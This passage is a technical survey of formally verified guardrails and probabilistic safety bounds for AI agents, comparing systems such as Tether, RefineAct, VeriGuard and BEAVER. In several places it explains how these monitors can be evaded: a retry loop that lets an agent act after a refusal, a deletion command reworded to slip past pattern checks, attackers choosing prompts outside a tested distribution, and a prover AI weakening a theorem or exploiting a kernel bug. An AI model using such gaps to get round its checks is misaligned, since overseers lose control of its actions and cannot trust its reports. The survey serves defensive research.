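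Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, reports that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, a language for access rules developed at Amazon. One reason is that comparing Cedar rule sets is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches an answer. Another is that Cedar offers a path to rules about sequences of actions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already has a tool that compares two sets of Cedar rules and reports, for instance, that they allow exactly the same requests or that one is more permissive. When the tool reports that a property is violated, at least one request does violate it.

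The case for proof is stronger when an AI system writes the rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a similar Z3-based tool for another rule language, CEL, and warns that an AI agent may write rules that fit the existing unit tests but fail on inputs the tests left out. Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes AWS Greenlight, which combines proofs with tests. A language model drafts the rules, and automated reasoning checks them for conflicts and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Teams can also test a proposed rule by seeing which recorded calls it would have blocked. This test is necessary because rules that block everything have no conflicts.

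### Rules that depend on earlier actions

To enforce a rule about the order of actions, a checker needs a state that records what has happened so far. *LEANGUARD* (2026) handles such rules for agents with fixed tools. In one example, an agent tries to make a payment before the customer has confirmed it, using a card that isn't on the customer's account. The checker rejects the call and returns the reason, the agent asks the customer, and the checker accepts the corrected call.

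The developers used Lean to prove that the checker's decisions agree with a separately written definition of what the rules mean over time. Writing the definition separately makes it less likely that the specification merely repeats the code. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents without the checker made at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it made none. With the checker's feedback, the agents' task success didn't change significantly.

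Shell commands are harder to check, because the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and puts its network requests on hold. It records the command's requests to the operating system and summarises them as a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds of action, including reading, copying and uploading. A rule engine written in Lean then decides whether to keep or discard the changes.

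Each file is labelled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order. A copy of a Secret file is also Secret. Tether tracks T, the highest label of anything the agent has read. If the agent must never see anything Secret, T must stay at Sensitive or below. Reading a file replaces T with the higher of T and the file's label, so both must be at most Sensitive before the read. The rule engine refuses the read if the file's label is Secret, which leaves only the condition on T. The calculation is the same as for the workspace, with a label in place of a path, except that labels change as the agent works.

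Sistla and colleagues proved several general facts about the engine, including that a new permissive rule can't override an existing refusal and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved that the 24 rules in their experiments maintain seven invariants over sequences of abstract actions of any length. One is that Secret data never goes to an outside host. Language models helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them.

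The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't establish that Tether has summarised a command correctly. The researchers tested the summaries with randomly generated scripts whose information flow they knew in advance. They also had a language model attack the system on ten tasks in a simple environment. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the faults it exposed. Everything else depends on the summaries being correct, and the evidence for that, though useful, comes from testing, which Hoare hoped to replace with proof.

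When Tether can't determine exactly what a command did with its data, it overestimates where the data went. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This errs towards refusal, as an inner approximation of a preimage does. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked in the main experiment, 17 involved commands that had searched through files they didn't need.

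That experiment replayed recorded runs of coding agents, some of which had a harmful side task. For comparison, the researchers used Auto Mode, a language model that reviews the actions of Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
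| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could model every action. The researchers also refined their rules on benchmark runs, so false alarms would probably be more common in an unfamiliar setting. Tether doesn't yet model background processes or databases, but the rules can block operations involving them altogether.

Rules of this kind still cannot recognise some harms, such as malicious code in a file that the agent has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues put 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other in this category, because judging them requires understanding the content. They suggest adding a trusted language model that classifies such actions for the rule engine. The proofs about the rules would still be valid, but they would apply to the real system only as far as the classifier was right.

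## Refinement rules applied to tool-using agents by a language model

The rules that PocketFlow and Tether enforce stay the same from task to task, so people can write them once and check them carefully. But a request like "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000" contains its own condition, which no rule written in advance will include. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) uses language models to turn each request into a small specification and refine it into a plan. Software then checks the agent's actions against the plan while the agent works. Batole, Khomh and Rajan present RefineAct as the first framework to apply refinement calculus to language-model agents at run time.

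### From a sentence to a plan

The bank transfer is the running example. First, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) translates the sentence into a goal predicate in Prolog, a programming language that answers queries by searching through facts and rules. The predicate contains the goal (transfer_money), the recipient (Alice), the amount (500), the threshold (1,000) and a label for the safety requirement (balance_check). If Prolog finds a syntax error, the model tries again.

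A stronger model (o1) then refines the goal into steps that use the available tools, and writes the conditions before and after each step.

| Step | Tool | Condition before | Condition after | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check_balance | None | balance_known(B) | None |
| 2 | transfer_money | balance_known(B) | transfer_complete | User confirms the details |

During the task, RefineAct intercepts each action before it reaches a tool and keeps a list of the postconditions established so far. If the agent tries to transfer the money first, balance_known(B) isn't on the list, so RefineAct blocks the transfer and prompts the agent to check the balance. After the agent does so, RefineAct inserts a confirmation step and allows the transfer. When the agent declares the task finished, RefineAct checks that transfer_complete is on the list.

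The $1,000 threshold is in the goal predicate but missing from the plan. Step 2 requires only a known balance, so $600 satisfies it as well as $1,600 does. The check against the plan will not catch this omission, but the agent has read the original sentence and may still respect the condition, and the user may notice the mistake when confirming.

The completion check can even push the agent towards the mistake. Suppose the agent finds a balance of $600 and correctly stops. Since transfer_complete isn't on the list, RefineAct rejects the answer and suggests making the transfer. The task ends only after the agent has used up its retries, with an explanation of the unmet requirement.

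### What the calculus would require

Let b be the balance. The request is to pay Alice if b > 1000 and otherwise do nothing, which needs the law for guarded choice. RefineAct has rules for sequences and for replacing a subgoal with a tool, but none for choice, so its plans can't branch. Without a branch, the balance check would have to establish b > 1000 before the transfer. Reading a balance can't guarantee that, so the first step would be a miracle. Weakening the condition to "the balance is known" makes the plan feasible, but it no longer refines the request.

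The rule for sequences is the standard law. The rule for tools allows a tool t to replace the specification [pre, post] if the Hoare triple {pre} t {post} holds, but RefineAct doesn't prove the triple. The model writes both conditions after reading the tool's name, parameters and description, and Prolog checks only that they are well formed. Proving such triples would be difficult because many tools are outside services whose code the agent's developers can't see.

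The general procedure records a postcondition as soon as RefineAct approves the action, although the bank example describes recording balance_known(B) after the balance check succeeds. Under the general procedure, if the bank's server fails to answer after the approval, the balance still counts as known and the transfer can go ahead. One could instead check each result after the tool has run.

The paper also explains how to add facts to the list but not how to remove them. In the calculus, a condition on the balance carries over past a later command only if the command's frame shows that it can't change the balance. RefineAct has no frames, so a smart-home agent that unlocks a door and then locks it could end up with both "unlocked" and "locked" on its list.

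To catch dangerous inputs, RefineAct searches the text of an action for patterns that the model wrote in advance. In one example, it rejects any command containing "rm -rf /", which would delete everything on a computer, and asks for consent if a command contains "rm -rf". The command "rm -r -f /" does the same damage but matches neither pattern. RefineAct would also reject "rm -rf /tmp/old", which deletes only one temporary folder, because it contains the first pattern.

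The most serious departure is that RefineAct can let an agent act after a refusal. When it blocks an action, the agent gets up to three attempts to revise it. If these fail and the action isn't a final answer, the agent may proceed with its last proposal. As described, this applies even to rejected actions, although the paper says elsewhere that those must never run. The containment proof for PocketFlow depended on the framework doing nothing after a refusal. That kind of guarantee is lost if an agent can get past a refusal by persisting, because a model that may output anything can then eventually do anything.

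RefineAct uses the notation of refinement without the proofs. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) describes a tool that uses both, but for ordinary code. A language model chooses a refinement law and writes the code, and an automated prover checks the proof obligations. After repeated failures, the tool goes back a step and the model tries another law.

Refinement proofs also exist for software that coordinates agents. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) covers systems in which several agents share data and one may act on information that another has already changed. It gives four proofs that the running code refines an abstract state machine, each with 17 to 31 obligations. The Verus verifier checked all four proofs, which rest on two stated axioms.

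### Results on simulated tasks

Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each run for safety and helpfulness. The last column in the table shows how often RefineAct approved a proposal it had sent back, once the agent had revised it.

| Domain | Tasks | Failures without RefineAct | Failures with it | Helpfulness without (0–3) | Helpfulness with | Successful revisions |
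|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 31 | 88% | 40% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 95% |
| Communication | 17 | 77% | 30% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 55% |
| Data management | 41 | 61% | 30% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 78% |
| Finance | 30 | 74% | 47% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Smart devices and robots | 25 | 84% | 48% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 51% |
| Overall | 144 | 77% | 39% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 68% |

The overall 77% is apparently the unweighted average of the five domains, and weighting by the number of tasks would make it about 75%. RefineAct added about 20 seconds to a task that otherwise took 34 seconds.

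The agents proposed 1,081 actions. RefineAct approved 548, approved another 231 subject to confirmation, sent 292 back for revision, and rejected 10. Batole and colleagues conclude from the few rejections that most violations come from taking actions in the wrong order, not from catastrophic proposals. But RefineAct would also reject few actions if the patterns missed dangerous inputs.

Failures fell by about half and helpfulness nearly doubled. The cause of these large improvements is less clear, because the paper is inconsistent about which model ran the agents. The implementation section names o1, but the evaluation lists GPT-4o-mini for both arms, and the discussion of limitations lists it for all experiments. If o1 ran only the agents with RefineAct, some of the improvement may come from a better model.

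Even if both agents used GPT-4o-mini, only the RefineAct agent had help from o1, which wrote the plan its feedback was based on. The paper compares this agent only with one that has neither the plan nor the checks, so the results can't separate the value of the checks from the value of a good plan. A useful third arm would give the agent o1's plan as advice, without checking.

### Correct logic and a 39% failure rate

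A failure rate of 39% means that about 56 of the 144 tasks still went wrong. Prolog may have answered every query correctly in those tasks, because it checks whether an action fits the predicates, while the scorer judges whether the run was safe for the user. Batole and colleagues acknowledge that the main threat to their results is that RefineAct enforces the predicates even if they misstate the user's intent.

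*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound for a request if it allows only what the user intends, and complete if it allows everything the user intends. The bank plan fails on both counts, because it allows a transfer from a balance of $600 and does not accept stopping as a way to finish. No program can check either property in general, since only the user knows what the request meant.

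Dropping a condition is a familiar mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that some models omit parts of a statement when formalising it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low because each rests on one or two studies, so these percentages may not hold for other models or languages.

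Some of the failures may have other causes. A tool may not satisfy its postcondition, or a dangerous input may match no pattern. The inserted confirmation step also already contains a statement of approval, and the paper doesn't describe a user who can refuse. If every confirmation succeeds automatically, the 231 actions approved subject to confirmation had little extra protection. The paper doesn't report how many failures had each cause, but it suggests that finance and smart devices did worst because payments can require several authorisations that the translation may miss, and physical conditions are hard to express in logic.

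### Rules written by hand

One way to avoid mistranslation is to have people write the rules. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. One example rule also concerns bank transfers. Before any transfer, it checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it asks the user to inspect the transfer. Each condition is an ordinary Python function, so the rule's reliability depends on the function that decides who counts as family.

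With hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. It also stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any hazardous instructions, when the robot had previously carried out up to 79% of them in some categories. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A simulated car obeyed the traffic laws in all eight test scenarios. However, the researchers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks, and an operator would have to anticipate the risks without such a list.

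When o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too broad. Asked to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, o1 banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. (For the robot, the paper gives 95.56% both as the share of risky cases stopped and as the precision, next to a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of risky cases stopped, so these figures can't all be right.)

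### A proof about the checking code

A language model can also write the checks in advance, with a verifier proving that they meet their specification. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a model turn a security request into a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with the function's precondition and postcondition. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if nobody is available. It then tests the function, and the verifier Nagini proves the Hoare triple.

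This supplies the kind of proof that RefineAct lacks, but the triple covers only the checking function, not the agent or its tools. For the bank transfer, Nagini could prove that whenever the function returns "allow", its balance argument is above 1,000. At run time, another language model reads the agent's inputs and outputs and fills in that argument. If it reads $600 as $1,600, the function allows the transfer even though the proof is correct. The proof's conclusion applies to the account only if the argument equals the real balance, and nothing proves that it does.

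In a benchmark test, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and never when VeriGuard was in place. Asking a language model whether each action complied with the rules also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 40.2% of their legitimate tasks with that check, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard.

The researchers also added VeriGuard's components one at a time. Generating the function reduced the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the later validation and testing reduced it to zero before Nagini proved anything. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the proof makes agents safer. The proof may still be worth having, since it covers inputs the benchmark doesn't contain.

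Another VeriGuard experiment is relevant to RefineAct's retries. When VeriGuard only warned agents about a violation and let them make a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. When it also blocked the offending tool call, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed slightly more tasks.

### Proofs about the plan

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's workflow before it runs. A workflow is a graph of steps, each with instructions for a language model. Another model annotates the steps with preconditions and postconditions, and Lean proves that earlier steps establish everything each step needs. In one case, the check found a step that was supposed to verify a software fix but had no access to the details of the fix.

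The proof relies on an assumption, called LLMExec, that if a step's precondition holds, the model *can* produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. This is the angelic reading of the model, so the proof shows that a good run is possible but does not guarantee one. After a run, the system looks for steps that broke the assumption, using Lean or Python where a condition is precise enough and a language model as judge where it isn't. A follow-up, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), uses the same combination of checks to reward individual steps while training agents.

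Wang, Huang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed, on each of two benchmarks and with five language models. On 50 hard programming problems, agents solved 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the others. On 100 questions about AI papers, they got 36.6% and 27.5% right. The check seems to identify better workflows, but with so few of them, other differences could contribute, such as the more precise instructions and better retry loops that the passing programming workflows tended to have. Human reviewers found 36 errors in 1,460 of the model's annotations, and correcting them didn't change which workflows passed. That error rate is much lower than in the planning benchmark, perhaps because each annotation describes a single short step.

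*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what RefineAct set out to do. Its plans can branch, and Dafny checks them before the agent calls any tool. For each call, the facts the plan has established so far and the current branch condition must together imply the tool's precondition. Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the domain's policies. It rejects, for example, a plan that cancels an airline reservation without first checking whether the passenger has already flown.

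Soteria doesn't prove Hoare triples for the tools either, but it does test them. After each call, a monitor checks whether the result satisfies the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if it doesn't. The monitor also blocks any call that would break a policy, whether or not the agent is following the plan.

If a monitor only blocks unsafe actions, the agent may be unable to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. In Soteria, a blocked agent can use the verified plan to find another way to proceed. On 207 tasks with four language models, agents using Soteria completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best competing method. They followed the specifications in every run, compared with at most 93% of runs for the alternatives.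 The perfect score is not very surprising, because it measures compliance with the same specifications that the monitor enforces.

A language model drafts these specifications, and the researchers then correct them by going through each policy clause by clause. This is practical because an airline's cancellation policy applies to thousands of requests. The review doesn't help with the $1,000 threshold, which comes from one user's request and isn't in any policy. Unless someone adds the threshold to the specifications, Dafny would accept a plan that ignores it.

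## Bounds on the chance that a model breaks a rule

The proofs about frameworks cover actions that ordinary code can refuse. Other rules concern the text itself. A language model writes text one token at a time, usually picking each token at random from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every token has some chance of coming next, so almost any text that breaks a rule can occur. For this reason, one usually can't prove that the model never breaks the rule, but one can hope to prove a limit on how often it does.

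### Expected values in place of conditions

Dijkstra's weakest precondition treats a random choice as demonic, so one bad outcome rules out a starting state, however unlikely that outcome is. In the early 1980s, Dexter Kozen developed a calculus that accounts for the probabilities of a program's random choices. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan later helped extend it to programs that also contain demonic choices.

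In this calculus the postcondition is a function f that assigns a number to each final state, for example 1 if the state is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The expectation transformer wp(S, f) gives the expected value of f after S runs, for each starting state. If S contains demonic choices, wp(S, f) is the lowest expected value they can produce. When f is always 0 or 1, wp(S, f) is the guaranteed probability of ending in an acceptable state.

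| Command | Expected value of f at the start |
|---|---|
| Assignment, x := E | f with E in place of x |
| Sequence, S then T | wp(S, wp(T, f)) |
| S with probability p, otherwise T | p × wp(S, f) + (1 − p) × wp(T, f) |
| Demonic choice between S and T | The smaller of wp(S, f) and wp(T, f) |
| Angelic choice between S and T | The larger of wp(S, f) and wp(T, f) |

A weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one, so a random choice refines a demonic choice between the same commands. The proof for PocketFlow therefore also covers a model that samples its actions.

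Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action with probability 0.001 at each step. Let ok start at 1 and change to 0 once that happens, and let f be ok. Working backward through the last step gives 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × ok = 0.999 × ok, and each earlier step multiplies this by 0.999 again. Over 100 steps, the chance of no forbidden action is therefore 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one rises to about 63%.

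The steps needn't be independent if 0.001 bounds the chance of breaking the rule in every state, including states an adversary has steered the agent into. The chance that a run of n steps never breaks the rule is then at least 0.999ⁿ, by the same argument as for chained subtasks. An average rate of 0.001 is much less informative. If one agent in a thousand is faulty and breaks the rule at every step, only 0.1% of runs break it, however long they are. If every run of 1,000 steps contains one forbidden action at a random moment, the average is the same but every run breaks the rule.

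The union bound covers all these cases. It says that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step. *TRACE* (2026) uses it to show how small risks add up over a conversation. For the agent, the bound is 10% over 100 steps, which is close to the exact figure, but 100% over 1,000 steps, which is uninformative because no probability can be higher. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups the states of a conversation into modes and separately bounds the chance of staying safe within a mode and of moving safely to another. This guarantees a chance of staying safe about twice as high as the one from multiplying a single worst-case figure across steps.

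### Searching the tree of possible outputs

A language model's chance of giving an acceptable response after a text s is the average of its chances after s followed by each possible next token t, weighted by the probability of t. Expanding this average token by token produces a tree of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the tree contains more than 10¹⁶⁵ sequences of 32 tokens, so nobody can calculate the average exactly.

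Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, explore part of the tree and bound the rest. Their method needs a prefix-closed rule, meaning that once a text has broken the rule, no continuation can repair it. Such a rule is a safety property applied to text, since every violation shows up after finitely many tokens. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, draw the same parallel, comparing a harmful beginning of a text to a robot that has already hit an obstacle.

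The rule "never print a password" is prefix-closed, but "end with a warning" is not. The requirement that the output be a date such as 2024-10-15 is not prefix-closed either, because the partial output "2024" breaks it but can still become a date. Suresh and colleagues would replace that requirement with "the text so far could still become a date".

BEAVER keeps a list of unfinished texts that have not broken the rule, with the probability of each. It repeatedly takes the most probable one, runs the model once (a forward pass) to get the probabilities of the next token, and drops every continuation that breaks the rule. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished responses that obey the rule. The upper bound adds the total probability of the unfinished texts, as if all their continuations would obey the rule.

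In the paper's toy example, a model gets a request to list files and answers with a command. The rule forbids deleting files (rm), changing permissions (chmod) and touching the file /etc/passwd. The first pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "cat" 0.05 and an empty response 0.03. The other 0.17 is on "rm" and "chmod", which BEAVER can drop at once.

| Pass | Text expanded | Lower bound | Upper bound |
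|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing yet) | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 2 | ls | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| 3 | ls -la | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 4 | echo | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 5 | echo ~ | 0.66 | 0.83 |

After five passes, the chance of a permitted command is between 66% and 83%. The gap comes from three unfinished commands, "ls -R", "ls -la ." and "cat", the last of which could still open /etc/passwd.

The bounds are correct no matter when the search stops. Every permitted response is either already on the finished list or continues exactly one unfinished text, and the continuations of a text can't be more probable in total than the text itself. In terms of the predicate transformer, BEAVER replaces each expected value it hasn't calculated with 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper bound, and monotonicity ensures that the true value lies between the two results. The bounds apply to one prompt and one way of sampling. Changing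 the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, changes the probabilities and requires a new calculation.

### What BEAVER found

Suresh and colleagues tested four models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- 100 maths problems whose answer is a formula. The grammar of a formula gives a prefix-closed rule, and a solver checks the finished formula for correctness.
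- 100 requests for a person's email address, where the model must not reveal an address from the published emails of the energy company Enron.
- 204 pieces of Rust code to complete without a known type of security flaw, after a prompt that encourages insecure code.

They allowed 100 forward passes per prompt. For comparison, they sampled whole responses and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. In the last two tasks, a prompt counts as risky if the bounds prove that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time.

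| Model | Correct formulas, sampling | Correct formulas, BEAVER | Risky email prompts, sampling / BEAVER | Risky code prompts, sampling / BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1–43.3% | 34.3–35.6% | 15 / 67 | 9 / 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6–70.4% | 39.5–43.9% | 20 / 68 | 1 / 53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.4–54.1% | 40.4–42.6% | 16 / 66 | 2 / 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0–55.2% | 43.5–45.4% | 18 / 69 | 0 / 50 |

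The sampling method had little chance of doing well here, because 100 forward passes produce as few as three full responses of 32 tokens. In a later version of the paper, both methods could use up to 500 passes per email prompt. Their counts of risky prompts then differed by at most one, so BEAVER's advantage on that task was mainly that sampling needed about 13 times as many passes.

All these outputs are short, and 32 tokens is only two or three lines of code. A longer answer can take so many forms that no single wording is likely, which makes the search much less effective. The later version also covers reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers sampled the chains and ran BEAVER on the answer that followed each one. On prompts that invited toxic text, 301 of 500 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER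 could certify only one of the 301 answers as safe. Reading the chains could not replace checking the answers. In the code task, 164 of the same model's chains contained draft code that passed the security check, but 80 of the answers that followed were provably risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line.

BEAVER is therefore better at proving that a model is risky than that it is safe. If a few likely outputs break the rule, finding them is enough to prove the risk. To show that the risk is below 0.1%, BEAVER would have to find permitted responses with a total probability of more than 99.9%.

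Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses instead. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless text, use the difference to decide which branches to explore, and add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. Poor guidance makes the search less efficient, but the sum is still a valid lower bound on the risk. In one test, they asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model how to make an explosive, and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 0.8, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and could only put the risk below about 5%. The search proved that the risk was at least 6 in 10 million. The risk is therefore not zero, but its possible range is still very wide.

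### What a clean test run proves

BEAVER needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which companies rarely reveal for their best models. Statistical tests need only the outputs. Suppose n independent tests produce no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

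The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The bound is 0.3% for 1,000 clean tests, as it was for the car, and 0.03% for 10,000. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of n clean tests in a row would be less than 5%.

This is a one-sided case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a method from 1934 that also handles tests with failures. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction and gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n.

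Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 1% of an agent's 1,000-step tasks contain a forbidden action. If it tests single steps, it must show that the risk per step is below about 0.00001. This requires about 300,000 clean steps and an assumption about how the steps relate to each other. Testing whole tasks instead requires 299 clean tasks, which is also about 300,000 steps, but the company doesn't need the assumption because each task counts as one test.

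The formula still assumes that the tests are independent draws from the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use, that the system stays the same, and that someone chose n in advance. A team that patches a model after a failure can't apply the formula to a rerun of the same tests, because it has fitted the patch to them. If the checker detects only half of all failures, the true failure rate could be about 6/n.

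### Distributions of prompts

The main task is then to choose the distribution. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3LLM, which does this for conversations. It arranges potentially harmful questions in a graph, links those with similar meanings, and draws random conversations from the graph. One distribution picks questions independently, another follows links so that the conversation stays coherent, and a third uses the conversation so far to steer the model towards a harmful answer.

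According to a summary by the Amazon researchers on the team, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, a judge based on ChatGPT then labels the responses, and the Clopper–Pearson method turns the counts into bounds. Among the leading models of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier did best. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound on the chance of a catastrophic response exceeded 70% with one distribution of cybercrime conversations. The lower bounds are probably more useful than the upper bounds, because a high lower bound shows that a model is unsafe in conversations that someone has written down, while a low upper bound is reassuring only about conversations like those in the graph.

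In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide a programming language for defining such distributions for both images and text. Programs in this language draw prompts independently, so the statistical formulas apply. With one program, they found that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as input, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain.

Lumos can also run BEAVER on each prompt it draws, which gives a result that is proved for each prompt and statistical across prompts. With this method, Chaudhary and colleagues showed with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts. The later version of BEAVER also samples prompts, but from its own distribution. For the same model, 153 of 300 random email prompts were risky, so with 95% confidence, between 45.2% and 56.8% of all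 prompts in that distribution are risky. The first figure is a bound on the chance of a leak and the second is a range for the share of risky prompts, each under a different distribution, and neither predicts how often the model would leak an address in ordinary use.

### When an attacker chooses the prompt

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantee possible for deployed models, because network verifiers don't scale to them and some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs. Moon and Varshney rank guarantees about a distribution above those from a fixed set of tests, but below universal ones. Their proof about PocketFlow gives a universal guarantee for the agent's actions. So Chaudhary and colleagues may be right about the text a model writes, but a framework can give a stronger guarantee about actions.

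| Inputs covered | Example | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | BEAVER | Every other prompt, even the same one with a word changed |
| A distribution of prompts | C3LLM, Lumos | Prompts that the distribution rarely or never produces |
| Every input | PocketFlow's action rules | Effects that bypass the framework, and harm done by permitted text |

A guarantee for a distribution of prompts does not cover an attacker who can choose prompts without following that distribution. Let D(x) be the chance that a test uses prompt x, and r(x) the chance that the model breaks the rule when it gets x. Random tests bound the average of r(x), weighted by D(x). An attacker can aim for the largest r(x), which can be 1 even when the average is low. In the table of commands, drawing a test prompt is a random choice, and the attacker's choice of prompt is demonic.

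Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from a set of 10,000 equally likely prompts. The bound of 0.3% allows for about 30 prompts on which the model fails every time. Ordinary users who send prompts from this set would then see a failure about once in 333 requests. An attacker trying prompts at random would take just as long to find one, but could then send it repeatedly or post it online for others to use. With only 10,000 prompts, the company could test them all, but an attacker can also write a prompt that isn't in the set.

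C3LLM's third distribution partly addresses this by imitating an attacker, but it represents only one strategy with one list of questions. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who uses a different strategy.

A guarantee about random output could defeat such attackers only if it held for every prompt and accounted for repeated attempts. If no prompt had more than a 0.001 chance of producing a forbidden response, an attacker could still have up to a 63% chance of getting one within 1,000 attempts. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) aims for much smaller bounds. In its example, a company that can tolerate one response per year on a forbidden topic needs a bound of about one in a billion.

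The method limits how many times more probable a response can be under the system than under a reference model. The reference model never sees the user's prompt, so an attacker can't influence it. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 10⁻¹² and the limit is 1,000, no prompt can raise the probability of that response above 10⁻⁹. But this bound applies to only one exact wording. A forbidden answer can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and their probabilities may add up to far more than 10⁻⁹.

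## Asking an AI for a proof along with its work

When an AI's output is free text, a bound on the chance of a bad answer may be the best guarantee available. For code, one can get a stronger guarantee by checking the AI's work instead of verifying the AI itself. The user asks for a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a separate program checks the proof. George Necula proposed this in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) for software from untrusted sources, and it works equally well when the untrusted source is a language model.

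### Why the author's motives don't matter

Suppose an AI delivers a policy for the agent on the windy line, along with a set of positions it claims is an invariant, and the AI may be trying to make the agent fall. A checker only has to confirm that the set is an invariant, regardless of how the AI found it or why it chose it. For {0..5}, that means going through the twelve cases. If the AI delivers the careless policy, no set it could supply will pass, because that policy has no invariant inside the safe positions.

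Rocq and Lean do the same for mathematics in general. Each has a kernel, a fairly small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The kernel can check a finished proof without any record of the thousands of failed attempts an AI may have needed to find it.

The AI can still cheat by changing what it proves. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) lists several ways, including weakening the theorem, altering a definition it uses, and adding a convenient axiom. To prevent this, the paper's system keeps a copy of the specification that the agent can't edit. An outside program replays each submission in a clean environment, compares the theorem and every definition it depends on with that copy, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

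The kernel is a possible target too. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model has exploited a bug in the kernel. A system trained to get proofs accepted might find such a bug, whereas a mathematician is unlikely to write a false proof that happens to depend on one.

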